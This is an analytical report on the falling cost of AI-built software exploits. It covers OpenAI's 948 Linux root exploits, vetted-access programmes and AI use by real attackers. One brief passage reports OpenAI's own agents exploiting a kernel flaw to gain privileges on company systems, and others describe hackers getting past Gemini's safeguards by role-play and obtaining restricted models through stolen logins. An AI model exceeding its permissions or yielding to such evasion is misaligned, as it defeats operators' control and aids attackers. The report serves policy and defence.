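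The $1,279 is about an eighth of the Arizona group's $10,000 bounty from Google and about a seventeenth of the illustrative $22,000 for 22 days of expert work. The comparison with expert work understates the saving in one respect, because OpenAI's figure includes the work of finding the flaw, which the 22 days leave out. The comparison with the bounty is looser, because the bounty was a reward Google chose to offer and no reward programme is likely to pay that much 948 times.

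### How much depends on the model

The run used OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which the company announced on 5 November, the day after it published the results. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 exploits with the same surrounding software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model therefore built 5.7 times as many.

Sol's exploits may have cost less than 5.7 times as much each, because a weaker model may give up sooner and cost less to run. If Sol's run had also cost $1,213,430, each exploit would have cost about $7,300. The two models would have had the same cost per exploit if Sol's run had cost about $212,000. Even $7,300 is well below $22,000, so a model one step behind may already have been cheaper than an expert, at least for the easier flaws.

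In June 2026, OpenAI announced 24 Linux root exploits by GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Hacker News presents the October run as building on that work, but the June number came from a different project, so the increase from 24 to 948 doesn't measure the model's improvement alone. A larger budget and better software around the model probably account for much of the increase.

Results on the ExploitGym benchmark depend less on the size of the search, because the agent must exploit the particular flaw it is given. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In May, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested had solved about 17% with standard defences off, although OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts than they did. In these tests, the strongest model still failed on about half of the flaws it was given.

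### What the $1,279 leaves out

OpenAI's average covers only the use of the model. The company also had to design the pipeline, set up the test systems and fix whatever went wrong in earlier runs. If five engineers each spent 125 working days on this at $1,000 a day, the labor would cost $625,000, or about $659 for each of the 948 exploits.

People also checked the results. If a researcher spent a full day on each exploit and its fix, the review would add another $1,000 to the average. Both additions together raise the average from $1,279 to about $2,900. The real amounts could be quite different, but they would have to be much larger to bring the average back to $22,000. In a run of this size, exploits have become much cheaper to build even when the omitted costs are included.

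The bill includes work that an attacker wouldn't pay for. The agents wrote fixes and built 291 information leaks that don't give root access by themselves. API credits also reflect the price that OpenAI charges its customers, not what it spends on running its computers. That price is the right measure for a customer, but few people could have bought the same run at any price, because the model was unreleased in October and OpenAI first offered it only to a select group of approved customers.

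Reliability is harder to put a price on. The exploits worked on one commonly used Linux distribution in OpenAI's test environment, but a company's server may have a different kernel version, different hardware or programs that keep rearranging memory. If an exploit succeeds half the time and crashes the machine otherwise, an attacker who tries it on 100 servers gets into about 50 and alerts the owners of the rest. Two of the new techniques OpenAI's agents found were meant to make exploits more reliable, but success in a test environment is weak evidence that an exploit will work on unfamiliar machines.

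STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) gives an idea of how much work this last part can involve. A researcher at the firm built a Linux root exploit for the hacking contest TyphoonPwn 2026 and adapted it to a specific target, the desktop version of CentOS 9. AI helped find the bug, write a program demonstrating it and improve the exploit's timing. The researcher found the AI useful for trying things quickly, but thought it reasoned poorly and had clear blind spots. Human judgement remained crucial, especially in fine-tuning. The researcher may have used a much weaker model than GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI's agents might need less help. If an attacker does need that help, a few days of an expert's time would cost more than the $1,279 of model use.

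The figure also applies only to local exploits on Linux. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, whereas the agents in KEX-bench did much worse on Windows, where they had to work without the source. No comparable run exists for a Mac with MIE, where three experts working with Mythos Preview spent up to about 19 person-days on one exploit. Because a local exploit requires a foothold on the machine, an attacker also has to pay for other parts of the attack.

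### One exploit instead of 948

An attacker who wants only one exploit might not get it for the average price. OpenAI's agents could search wherever flaws seemed likely and drop the ones that led nowhere. They also had ten new techniques. If the agents shared these, or if the pipeline's designers had learned from earlier runs, work on one flaw made the next cheaper to exploit. An attacker who starts from nothing and needs one exploit pays the full cost of the first technique without spreading it over later exploits.

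The setup cost per exploit grows even more. Building the pipeline, at an assumed $625,000, adds $659 per exploit when spread over 948 exploits and the full amount when there is only one. Most people who wanted only one exploit would instead use an ordinary agent program, which costs little but might find less. In KEX-bench, changing only the agent program nearly halved one model's Linux results.

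Someone who needs only one exploit can stop at the first success. Suppose each candidate flaw costs $526 to find and pursue and has a 41% chance of giving root access, independently of the others. The chance that five candidates all fail is 0.59 to the fifth power, or about 7%, so a buyer with about $2,600 would have a 93% chance of getting at least one exploit. The first exploit could cost less than the average if the agents happened to try the easiest flaws first.

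This calculation works only for a buyer who doesn't care which flaw the agents use. It also assumes that each candidate cost the same, although some of the money may have gone into studying the kernel as a whole. Anthropic's work on OpenBSD shows how an average can mislead a buyer who wants a particular result. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 each, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find the 27-year-old flaw. Anyone who wanted a flaw that serious had to be ready to pay for many other runs as well.

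The restriction matters more to a spy agency than to a criminal. A criminal who rents access to hundreds of Linux servers can use any root exploit that works on most of them. An agency that wants one minister's laptop needs an exploit that works on that laptop's operating system, version and settings, and might have to start over after an update. For such targets, the ExploitGym score of 48.5% is probably a better guide than the bulk average, but even in that benchmark the agent starts with a flaw that someone else has already found.

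### The price of finding one browser bug

In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which makes the tool that found Copy Fail, describes testing whether seven publicly available models could find a critical zero-day in Chrome's V8 engine. The bug wasn't in the models' training data.

| Date of the run | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $350 | Not found after 25 hours |
| July 2026 | $43 | Found |
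| September 2026 | $4.24 | Found in 13 minutes |

These figures come from Xint, which sells automated security testing to companies worried about such attacks. Xint dates the failed run to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another, which would put it before May.

The price fell by about nine tenths between July and September. Two successful runs on one bug are too few to project that rate forward, and luck could explain some of the drop. If a $4.24 run succeeded only 8 times in 100, as o3 did in Heelan's experiment with a known flaw, finding the bug would cost $53 on average. An attacker could easily afford that, but it is at least as much as the July run cost.

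Xint also knew that there was a bug to find. Someone who searches V8 without knowing this must also pay for searches that find nothing, and can't be sure when to stop. The figures cover only discovery. An attacker would still have to build an exploit and then escape the browser's sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs websites' code. Standard defences stopped most of the V8 exploits in ExploitGym.

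The model failed to find the bug at a cost of $350, and spending twice as much might not have helped. Finding it for $43 was probably a more important change than the later fall to $4, which matters only to someone who wants to search a great deal of code.

### What a year's supply costs

An exploit stops working on a machine when its owner installs the fix, so an attacker who wants lasting access to new targets must keep replacing it. A simple formula describes the cost:

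yearly cost = fixed cost + cost per exploit × number of replacements

The fixed cost includes salaries, servers and the software that directs the agents, and it doesn't depend on how many exploits the attacker needs in a year. The number of replacements per year is roughly 365 divided by the number of days an exploit lasts. If an exploit lasts 30 days, the attacker needs about twelve a year, which cost $15,348 in model use at $1,279 each.

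| How long an exploit lasts | Exploits needed per year | Expert days, at 22 each | Model use, at $1,279 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.14 | 3 | $185 |
| 1 year | 1 | 22 | $1,279 |
| 90 days | 4 | 88 | $5,116 |
| 30 days | 12 | 264 | $15,348 |
| 7 days | 52 | 1,144 | $66,508 |

Before AI, replacing exploits that each lasted 30 days would have kept one expert busy for more than a normal working year, and replacing exploits that lasted seven days would have required four or five experts. Few criminal groups could have hired them. With AI, the same supply costs less than one engineer's salary if the bulk average holds. Quick fixes still protect the people who install them, but on their own they no longer make an attacker's supply of exploits very expensive.

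The fixed cost limits how much an attacker can save through cheaper exploits. Suppose a group needs twelve exploits a year and spends $100,000 a year on everything else. With experts at $1,000 a day, the exploits cost $264,000 and the total is $364,000. With AI, the total is about $115,000. The cost of the exploits has fallen by 94%, but the total has fallen by only 68%. If exploits then became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only another 12%.

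The 30 days are an assumption, and exploit lifetimes are hard to estimate. A later RAND report on how the US Marine Corps should invest in cyber weapons builds on a model that varies a weapon's cost, development time and useful life. Its sources on how long zero-day exploits last were limited in both number and quality.

Cheaper exploits might also shorten those lifetimes. BUSBY's zero-days could last for years partly because few people were searching the same code. If many groups run similar models on the Linux kernel, they are likely to find some of the same flaws, and one group may report a flaw that another is using. Apple credited five parties, including Calif, with finding the type confusion used in the Mac exploit. OpenAI reports the flaws it finds to the kernel's maintainers, so anyone secretly using one of the 948 may soon lose it.

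The effect could be large enough to cancel the saving. An exploit that costs $22,000 and lasts 6.9 years comes to about $3,200 per year of use. An exploit that costs $1,279 is cheaper per year only if it lasts longer than about 147 days. If lifetimes fell to 30 days, attackers would pay almost five times as much per year as BUSBY's customers did in the old conditions. They would still be better off with AI, because without it an expert would have to replace exploits just as often, at a higher cost.

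Attackers can avoid much of this expense by choosing victims who update slowly, since an N-day exploit keeps working much longer on their machines. If someone has already published the exploit, the attacker may not need to spend anything on a model.

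## Who can use the most capable tools

Only customers OpenAI has approved can buy access to the model that built Linux root exploits for $1,279 each. A criminal would have to get that approval under false pretences, pay an expert to get more out of a weaker model, or wait until a model that anyone can download is as capable. Any of these could cost more than running the model.

Access and skill can partly replace each other. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run code on a machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. The example suggests that someone with the strongest model needs to know little about exploits, although these users were still engineers and worked for the company that built the model.

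A weaker model needs more help from an expert. When Calif built its FreeBSD exploit with an earlier Claude model, the person directing it had to know which ideas to reject. If an exploit built with a public model still takes five days of work by an expert paid $1,000 a day, it costs more than $5,000, and a criminal must first find an expert willing to break the law. Restricting the strongest models therefore most hinders attackers who have no experts of their own.

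### Anthropic's restricted release

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads and writes).

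In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

A week later, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Since then, anyone has been able to pay to use the underlying model, so it is mainly the safeguards that keep the public from using Anthropic's best hacking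 abilities.

Vetted organisations can also lose access. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. In April it was focusing less on limiting what its models could do and more on checking who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to let thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams use models that refuse less security work.

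GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI explains in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it trained this first version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Under the terms that applied in June, OpenAI reviewed every application, and a contract or purchase did not guarantee approval.

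In August, OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research, including exploit building. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain, that each option completed in an internal test:

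| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The lower tier therefore offers hardly more than the public model for exploit building. The test measures how often a model complies with a request, not how much a determined attacker could get out of it over many attempts.

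OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber, the model used in the Linux run, to a select group of Red customers. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, a step above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and says all Red customers will get it later. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the staged release to concern about misuse.

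### Who gets in now

Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers on 6 October and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest. Its access policy and OpenAI's have become more alike, since Anthropic now lets individuals apply for some Mythos access, while OpenAI initially limited its strongest cyber model to a small group.

| Tier | Who can apply | Exploit building |
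|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No, but users may check whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Yes |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Yes, including for tests of critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Very little |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Yes |

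Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A security firm also needs evidence of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without such evidence can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks but currently takes longer because of high demand. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government and sets no target time for them.

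Users with access pay much less than in April. Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

A criminal could pose as a security firm, but would have to provide documents and work under Anthropic's monitoring. Stealing an approved customer's login might be easier. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September, and from 15 December Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived access keys for its lowest tier. These measures make stolen logins less useful, but an intruder who controls an approved employee's computer might still gain access.

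### What anyone can already use

Public models still help with much of the work, partly because many steps look the same whether a defender or an attacker asks for them. OpenAI recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5 for reviewing code and fixing flaws, both of which require the model to recognise flaws.

Bynario found its Screen Sharing bug with an automated workflow built on GPT-5.5, according to Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*. Calif doesn't mention whether Bynario had vetted access, which would have loosened the model's safeguards. Either way, a publicly sold model helped a professional firm find a serious flaw in macOS. But Vilaça found a worse one in the same program, apparently without a model.

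Exploits are harder to get from public models, but open-weight models are catching up there too. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases before users could install the updates. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to a report of 29 October listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Attackers who run GLM-5.3 on their own computers don't need anyone's approval, and no company can monitor what they do with it. Restricting the best American models may therefore already do little to prevent attacks that start from a published fix.

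### Kimi K3 and the Mac exploit

An unknown flaw or an unfamiliar defence is a harder test. Suiche gave Calif's July challenge to an agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agent had Calif's description of the bugs and worked mostly on a virtual machine running macOS 26.5.2. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but sometimes told it to think harder or drop an idea.

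By the fifth day the agent could write a value into kernel memory, which it had confirmed in three ways, and could read small pieces of that memory. On nine restarts it also worked out where macOS had put the kernel, but it did not get root. The project's timeline, *Calif MIE exploitation challenge*, records 43 active hours and about 8.8 million tokens. Even at the output price of Mythos 5.2, that many tokens would cost only about $350, so the price of the model was hardly the obstacle.

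The agent got stuck trying to find its own data in the kernel's memory, because the location changes every time the machine restarts. Calif's second bug, the memory leak, could have revealed the location, but the virtual machine was running so little else that the leaked memory rarely contained anything useful. The agent spent two days on this, much of it looking for a pattern in results that depended largely on luck. A busy physical Mac would probably have leaked more, so the attempt may understate what Kimi K3 can do.

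Besides the location, the agent still needed a way to turn its limited control of memory into root access without changing the records that Apple locks. Calif had solved this problem but left the technique out of its July post. The agent wrote the account of the attempt itself and concluded that the remaining work required no insight it had not already shown. That is hard to accept before it has completed the step. The account also leaves MIE out of its list of active defences, so the virtual machine may not have had the protection that made Calif's exploit notable.

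The comparison with Calif doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is, because Calif also had three experts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI institutes, shows the difference between models more clearly. The test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 made partial progress but never reached the last stage, running code of its choice. The best US models, with their safeguards turned off, reached that stage for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

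In both cases, Kimi K3 could complete part of the exploit but not finish it. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, reported about three months later, suggest that open-weight models may soon overcome this limitation. However, those exploits started from fixes, and Firefox on an ordinary computer is a different target from a Mac kernel. Suiche planned a second article comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution.

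### A lag of six to seven months

On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It scored GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, on its Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the index it uses to combine many test results into one score. It then looked at how much earlier the best closed models had reached the same score.

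In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated from its own tests that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

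The two estimates used different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew again between July and October. Both could be right if open-weight models have kept up with gradual progress but have not yet matched the jump that closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match that jump.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, the model's overall score matches the best closed models of January or February. Opus 4.6, released in February, almost never built exploits unaided in Anthropic's tests, yet GLM-5.3 built them for six Firefox releases. GLM-5.3 started from fixes and used a better agent program, which may explain much of the difference. Still, anyone planning around a six-month lag could find that a particular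 ability arrives earlier.

If the lag held for every ability, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November 2026, and would match GPT-6 Cyber in May or June 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

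AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Software makers with vetted access can search their own code with a restricted model and fix the flaws they find before others can find them with an open-weight model. Owners of machines can prepare without a restricted model by installing updates faster, replacing systems that no longer get them and taking services such as Screen Sharing off the public internet. AISI also points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

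A six-month lag leaves little time to fix flaws and install the fixes. Apple took 93 days from Calif's discovery of the first bugs to a fix, which would use up about half of the lag before any owner had installed it. The lag also gives no protection against flaws that open-weight models can already find.

### Does restriction help defenders?

Carlini and colleagues argue that powerful models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did, because developers will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. Before then, they warn, attackers could gain more if AI companies release models carelessly. On this view, restricting access for a few months is worthwhile even if everyone gets the same abilities later, because attackers can't use the important flaws fixed in that time against updated machines.

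Many defenders, however, have found that restrictions hinder their own work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the US models' safeguards had prevented them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Suiche's agent reported that the Mac project would have failed at the first crash log on an Anthropic or OpenAI model. A company dealing with a break-in may not be able to wait two days for approval, let alone two weeks.

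Z.ai used this argument when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once its parameters were public. That is a serious weakness in its case. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. OpenAI can close a user's account, but Z.ai can't take back a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

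Restricting access also gives the companies power over their customers' competitors. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as helping to decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A two-person security firm might lose work to a larger rival whose access lets it prove in an afternoon that a flaw is exploitable. None of the three companies is a neutral judge, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from selective access and Z.ai benefits when people choose its models.

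The complaint that smaller defenders have no tools is weaker now than it was in April. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and use Mythos to look for flaws. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. But Anthropic still bars individuals from the tiers that allow exploit building, which matters because vendors often prioritise reports that include a working exploit. Defenders outside the United States have a further concern because the US government helps review the highest tier and its export controls have already affected access to Mythos 5.

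These restrictions hinder states less. An intelligence agency can hire experts, run open-weight models on its own computers and adapt them in secret. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese agency would not need an American company's approval to use them. The restrictions probably hinder criminal groups that can't afford experts the most, but this effect shrinks as open-weight models improve.

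Vetted access would be easier to judge if software makers took the flaws they had fixed with restricted models, checked six months later how many an open-weight model could find, and published the result. A large overlap would mean that early access had let them fix many flaws attackers could otherwise have found and used. If open-weight models mostly found other flaws, the months of restricted access would have done much less to hinder attackers.

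## What attackers have done so far

Criminals and spies already use AI in their attacks, but mostly for tasks other than breaking into an operating system. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outside attacker using an AI-built exploit against macOS, Windows or Linux. Researchers have built many such exploits in laboratory tests. OpenAI's agents produced 948 for Linux in October. That month Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had built five exploit chains against major platforms, including Windows and Linux, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The flaws Anthropic reported now have fixes.

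### What an attack needs besides an exploit

A criminal with a Linux root exploit still needs a way onto a Linux machine. After delivering the exploit, the criminal has to stay unnoticed, reach the machines that hold something valuable and turn that access into money. AI has made some of these steps cheaper.

| Step | What attackers have used AI for |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researching a company's staff, suppliers and equipment |
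| Getting in | Tailoring deceptive messages, stealing logins, exploiting internet-facing systems |
| Hiding | Padding malware with harmless code |
| Moving through the network | Automating individual steps of a break-in |
| Making money | Little public evidence |

The evidence is strongest for attackers using AI to research their targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a May report on how hackers use AI, describes attackers asking models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. This helps them write convincing messages to people with access to money or sensitive data. One attacker tried to learn the exact model of a target's computer by asking the AI to look for photos of the person using it.

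AI also helps attackers steal logins, which can make an exploit unnecessary. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal thousands of logins. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, October 2026) covers ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with someone else's extortion software. They targeted about 62 organisations, using AI agents to break into internet-facing systems and steal data, but a human approved the agents' work.

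Attackers' use of AI to hide malware is more experimental. Google examined two malicious programs used against Ukrainian organisations that contained a lot of pointless code, probably to make them look harmless. One checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The other contained AI-generated comments labelling the blocks of code that did nothing.

Intruders also move through networks quickly. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another (their "breakout time"), according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike reported by TechInformed. The fastest took 27 seconds. Ordinary scripts can also work at that speed, so these figures don't show how much AI contributed.

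Attackers can pay less than the list price for AI models. Google found intermediaries that sell anonymous access to paid models, register accounts automatically and exploit free trials. But a cheaper model doesn't help much with negotiating a ransom or laundering stolen money without getting caught. Those steps may be the harder part for a group that already has good exploits.

### The zero-day exploit Google found in May

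Google's May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals had planned to use it together in a mass attack. The exploit was written for a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, not for an operating system. It bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code from a phone.

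Google's evidence that AI was involved came from the exploit's code, which contained many textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini.

The invented score is probably the strongest sign that a model was involved, since a criminal has little reason to make one up for a secret flaw. But the style of the code is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the program.

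Google argues from the kind of mistake involved that a model also found the flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof of identity. Fuzzers tend to miss such errors because they don't cause a crash, but a model can detect that the code doesn't do what its developer intended. Google's argument is plausible, but people find logic errors too, as Vilaça did in Apple's Screen Sharing.

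Google found the exploit first and told the tool's developer. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this discovery "may have prevented" the mass attack.

The exploit also required a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed a login for every system they wanted to enter. Criminals can buy stolen logins, and the exploit would have made those logins useful on systems that also require a second proof of identity.

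### Exploits built from published fixes

Other attackers have used AI to study flaws that are already public. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test demonstration exploits. Google says the group could hardly have managed so many exploits without AI. Other hackers tried to get past Gemini's safeguards by telling it to act as a security expert, in one case a specialist in routers.

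In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. On 16 November it reported one, which its researchers call exploit_agent. The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after fixes (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it. Google found the system and data from its victims on an exposed server.

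People must have built the system and connected it to AI models, but *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that no human took part in the attacks after that. The victims' data suggested that the targets were mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Whether these attacks count as advanced depends on the definition, since a website that has missed an update is much easier to attack than a modern kernel.

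Google has not named a group or country. It attributes the system to Russian speakers because the code contains Russian comments, including an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That reads like part of a conversation with a chatbot, so a model may also have written some of the system. The comments are weak evidence of who was behind the attack because anyone can ask a model to write them in Russian.

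A campaign against PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, seems to have done more damage. In late August, attackers began exploiting two flaws in its print servers that had no fix. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Riley describes its exploits as probably AI-built. At one victim, the intruders took over a domain administrator account, which controls an organisation's Windows network, within minutes of first getting in.

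However, most exploits that appear after a fix may be useless. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. Counting published exploits would greatly exaggerate the danger, though defenders might still have to check which ones work.

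### No confirmed cases against the main operating systems

None of the best-documented cases is a confirmed attack by an outsider on macOS, Windows or Linux with an AI-built exploit.

| Case | What the exploit attacked | AI's likely part | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' zero-day, May | Web administration tool | Finding the flaw and writing the exploit | High confidence at Google, based mainly on the code |
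| PaperCut, from late August | Print servers | Writing exploits for one later campaign | Suspected |
| exploit_agent, November | Web applications | Everything from studying the fix to running the exploit | Google found the system and its victims' data |
| Screen Sharing, August | macOS | Unknown | No public evidence that the attackers used AI |

The PaperCut campaign is the closest case to an attack on Windows with an AI-built exploit. The intruders gained control of a Windows network, but they got in through PaperCut's software, and nobody has reported that they used such an exploit against Windows itself.

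*OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the closest case for Linux, in which OpenAI's own agents, not an outside attacker, exploited a kernel flaw to gain greater privileges on the company's systems.

CISA added that flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and in September it added three more Linux kernel flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*). The list shows that attackers are exploiting Linux kernel flaws, but not whether they used AI to build the exploits, because CISA lists a flaw on evidence that it was exploited, regardless of how.

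Attackers have good reasons to start with targets other than the operating system. They can often reach a web application or a company's firewall directly over the internet, while most AI-built Linux exploits require existing access to the machine. Attackers who break into a web server may get the data they want without root access. Also, only vetted customers have had access to the strongest models for building kernel exploits.

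The groups that most need operating-system exploits are also good at hiding them. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups, and noted that these vendors have become more careful about secrecy. If such a company used AI to build an iPhone or Windows exploit, outsiders might not see the attack until years later, if ever, and would probably learn nothing about the model it used.

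### Disclosures have doubled, but attacks have grown less

AI has probably affected the number of known vulnerabilities more than the number of attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The table combines that paper's figures with the August zero-day count from Google's November report.

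| What Google counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 131 in January 2026 | 350 in August 2026 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Exploited high-risk vulnerabilities | 28 in all of 2025 | 75 from January to August 2026 |
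| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 on average in 2025 | 11 on average in 2026, but 22 in August |

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026, or about one in 431. A disclosure makes a flaw public, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. If Linux's maintainers fixed and disclosed all 948 flaws for which OpenAI built exploits, the number of disclosures would rise by 948 even if attackers had exploited none of them, and machines with the fixes would be safer.

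However, exploitation increased by about two thirds, from about 11 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, calculated from Google's totals. The proportional increase was much larger for high-risk flaws, from about two a month to nine.

Much of the growth came from N-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025. If their count follows the same rules as the count of 127 exploited vulnerabilities that year, the other 37 were N-days. In the first eight months of 2026, 11 zero-days a month would total 88, and the other 53 exploited vulnerabilities would be N-days. On these figures, N-day exploitation roughly doubled, from about three to seven a month, while zero-day exploitation rose by about half.

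This fits Google's suggestion that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse fixes than to look for new flaws, but it isn't proof, because the count shows what attackers exploited, not how they built their exploits. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company attributing the rise to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

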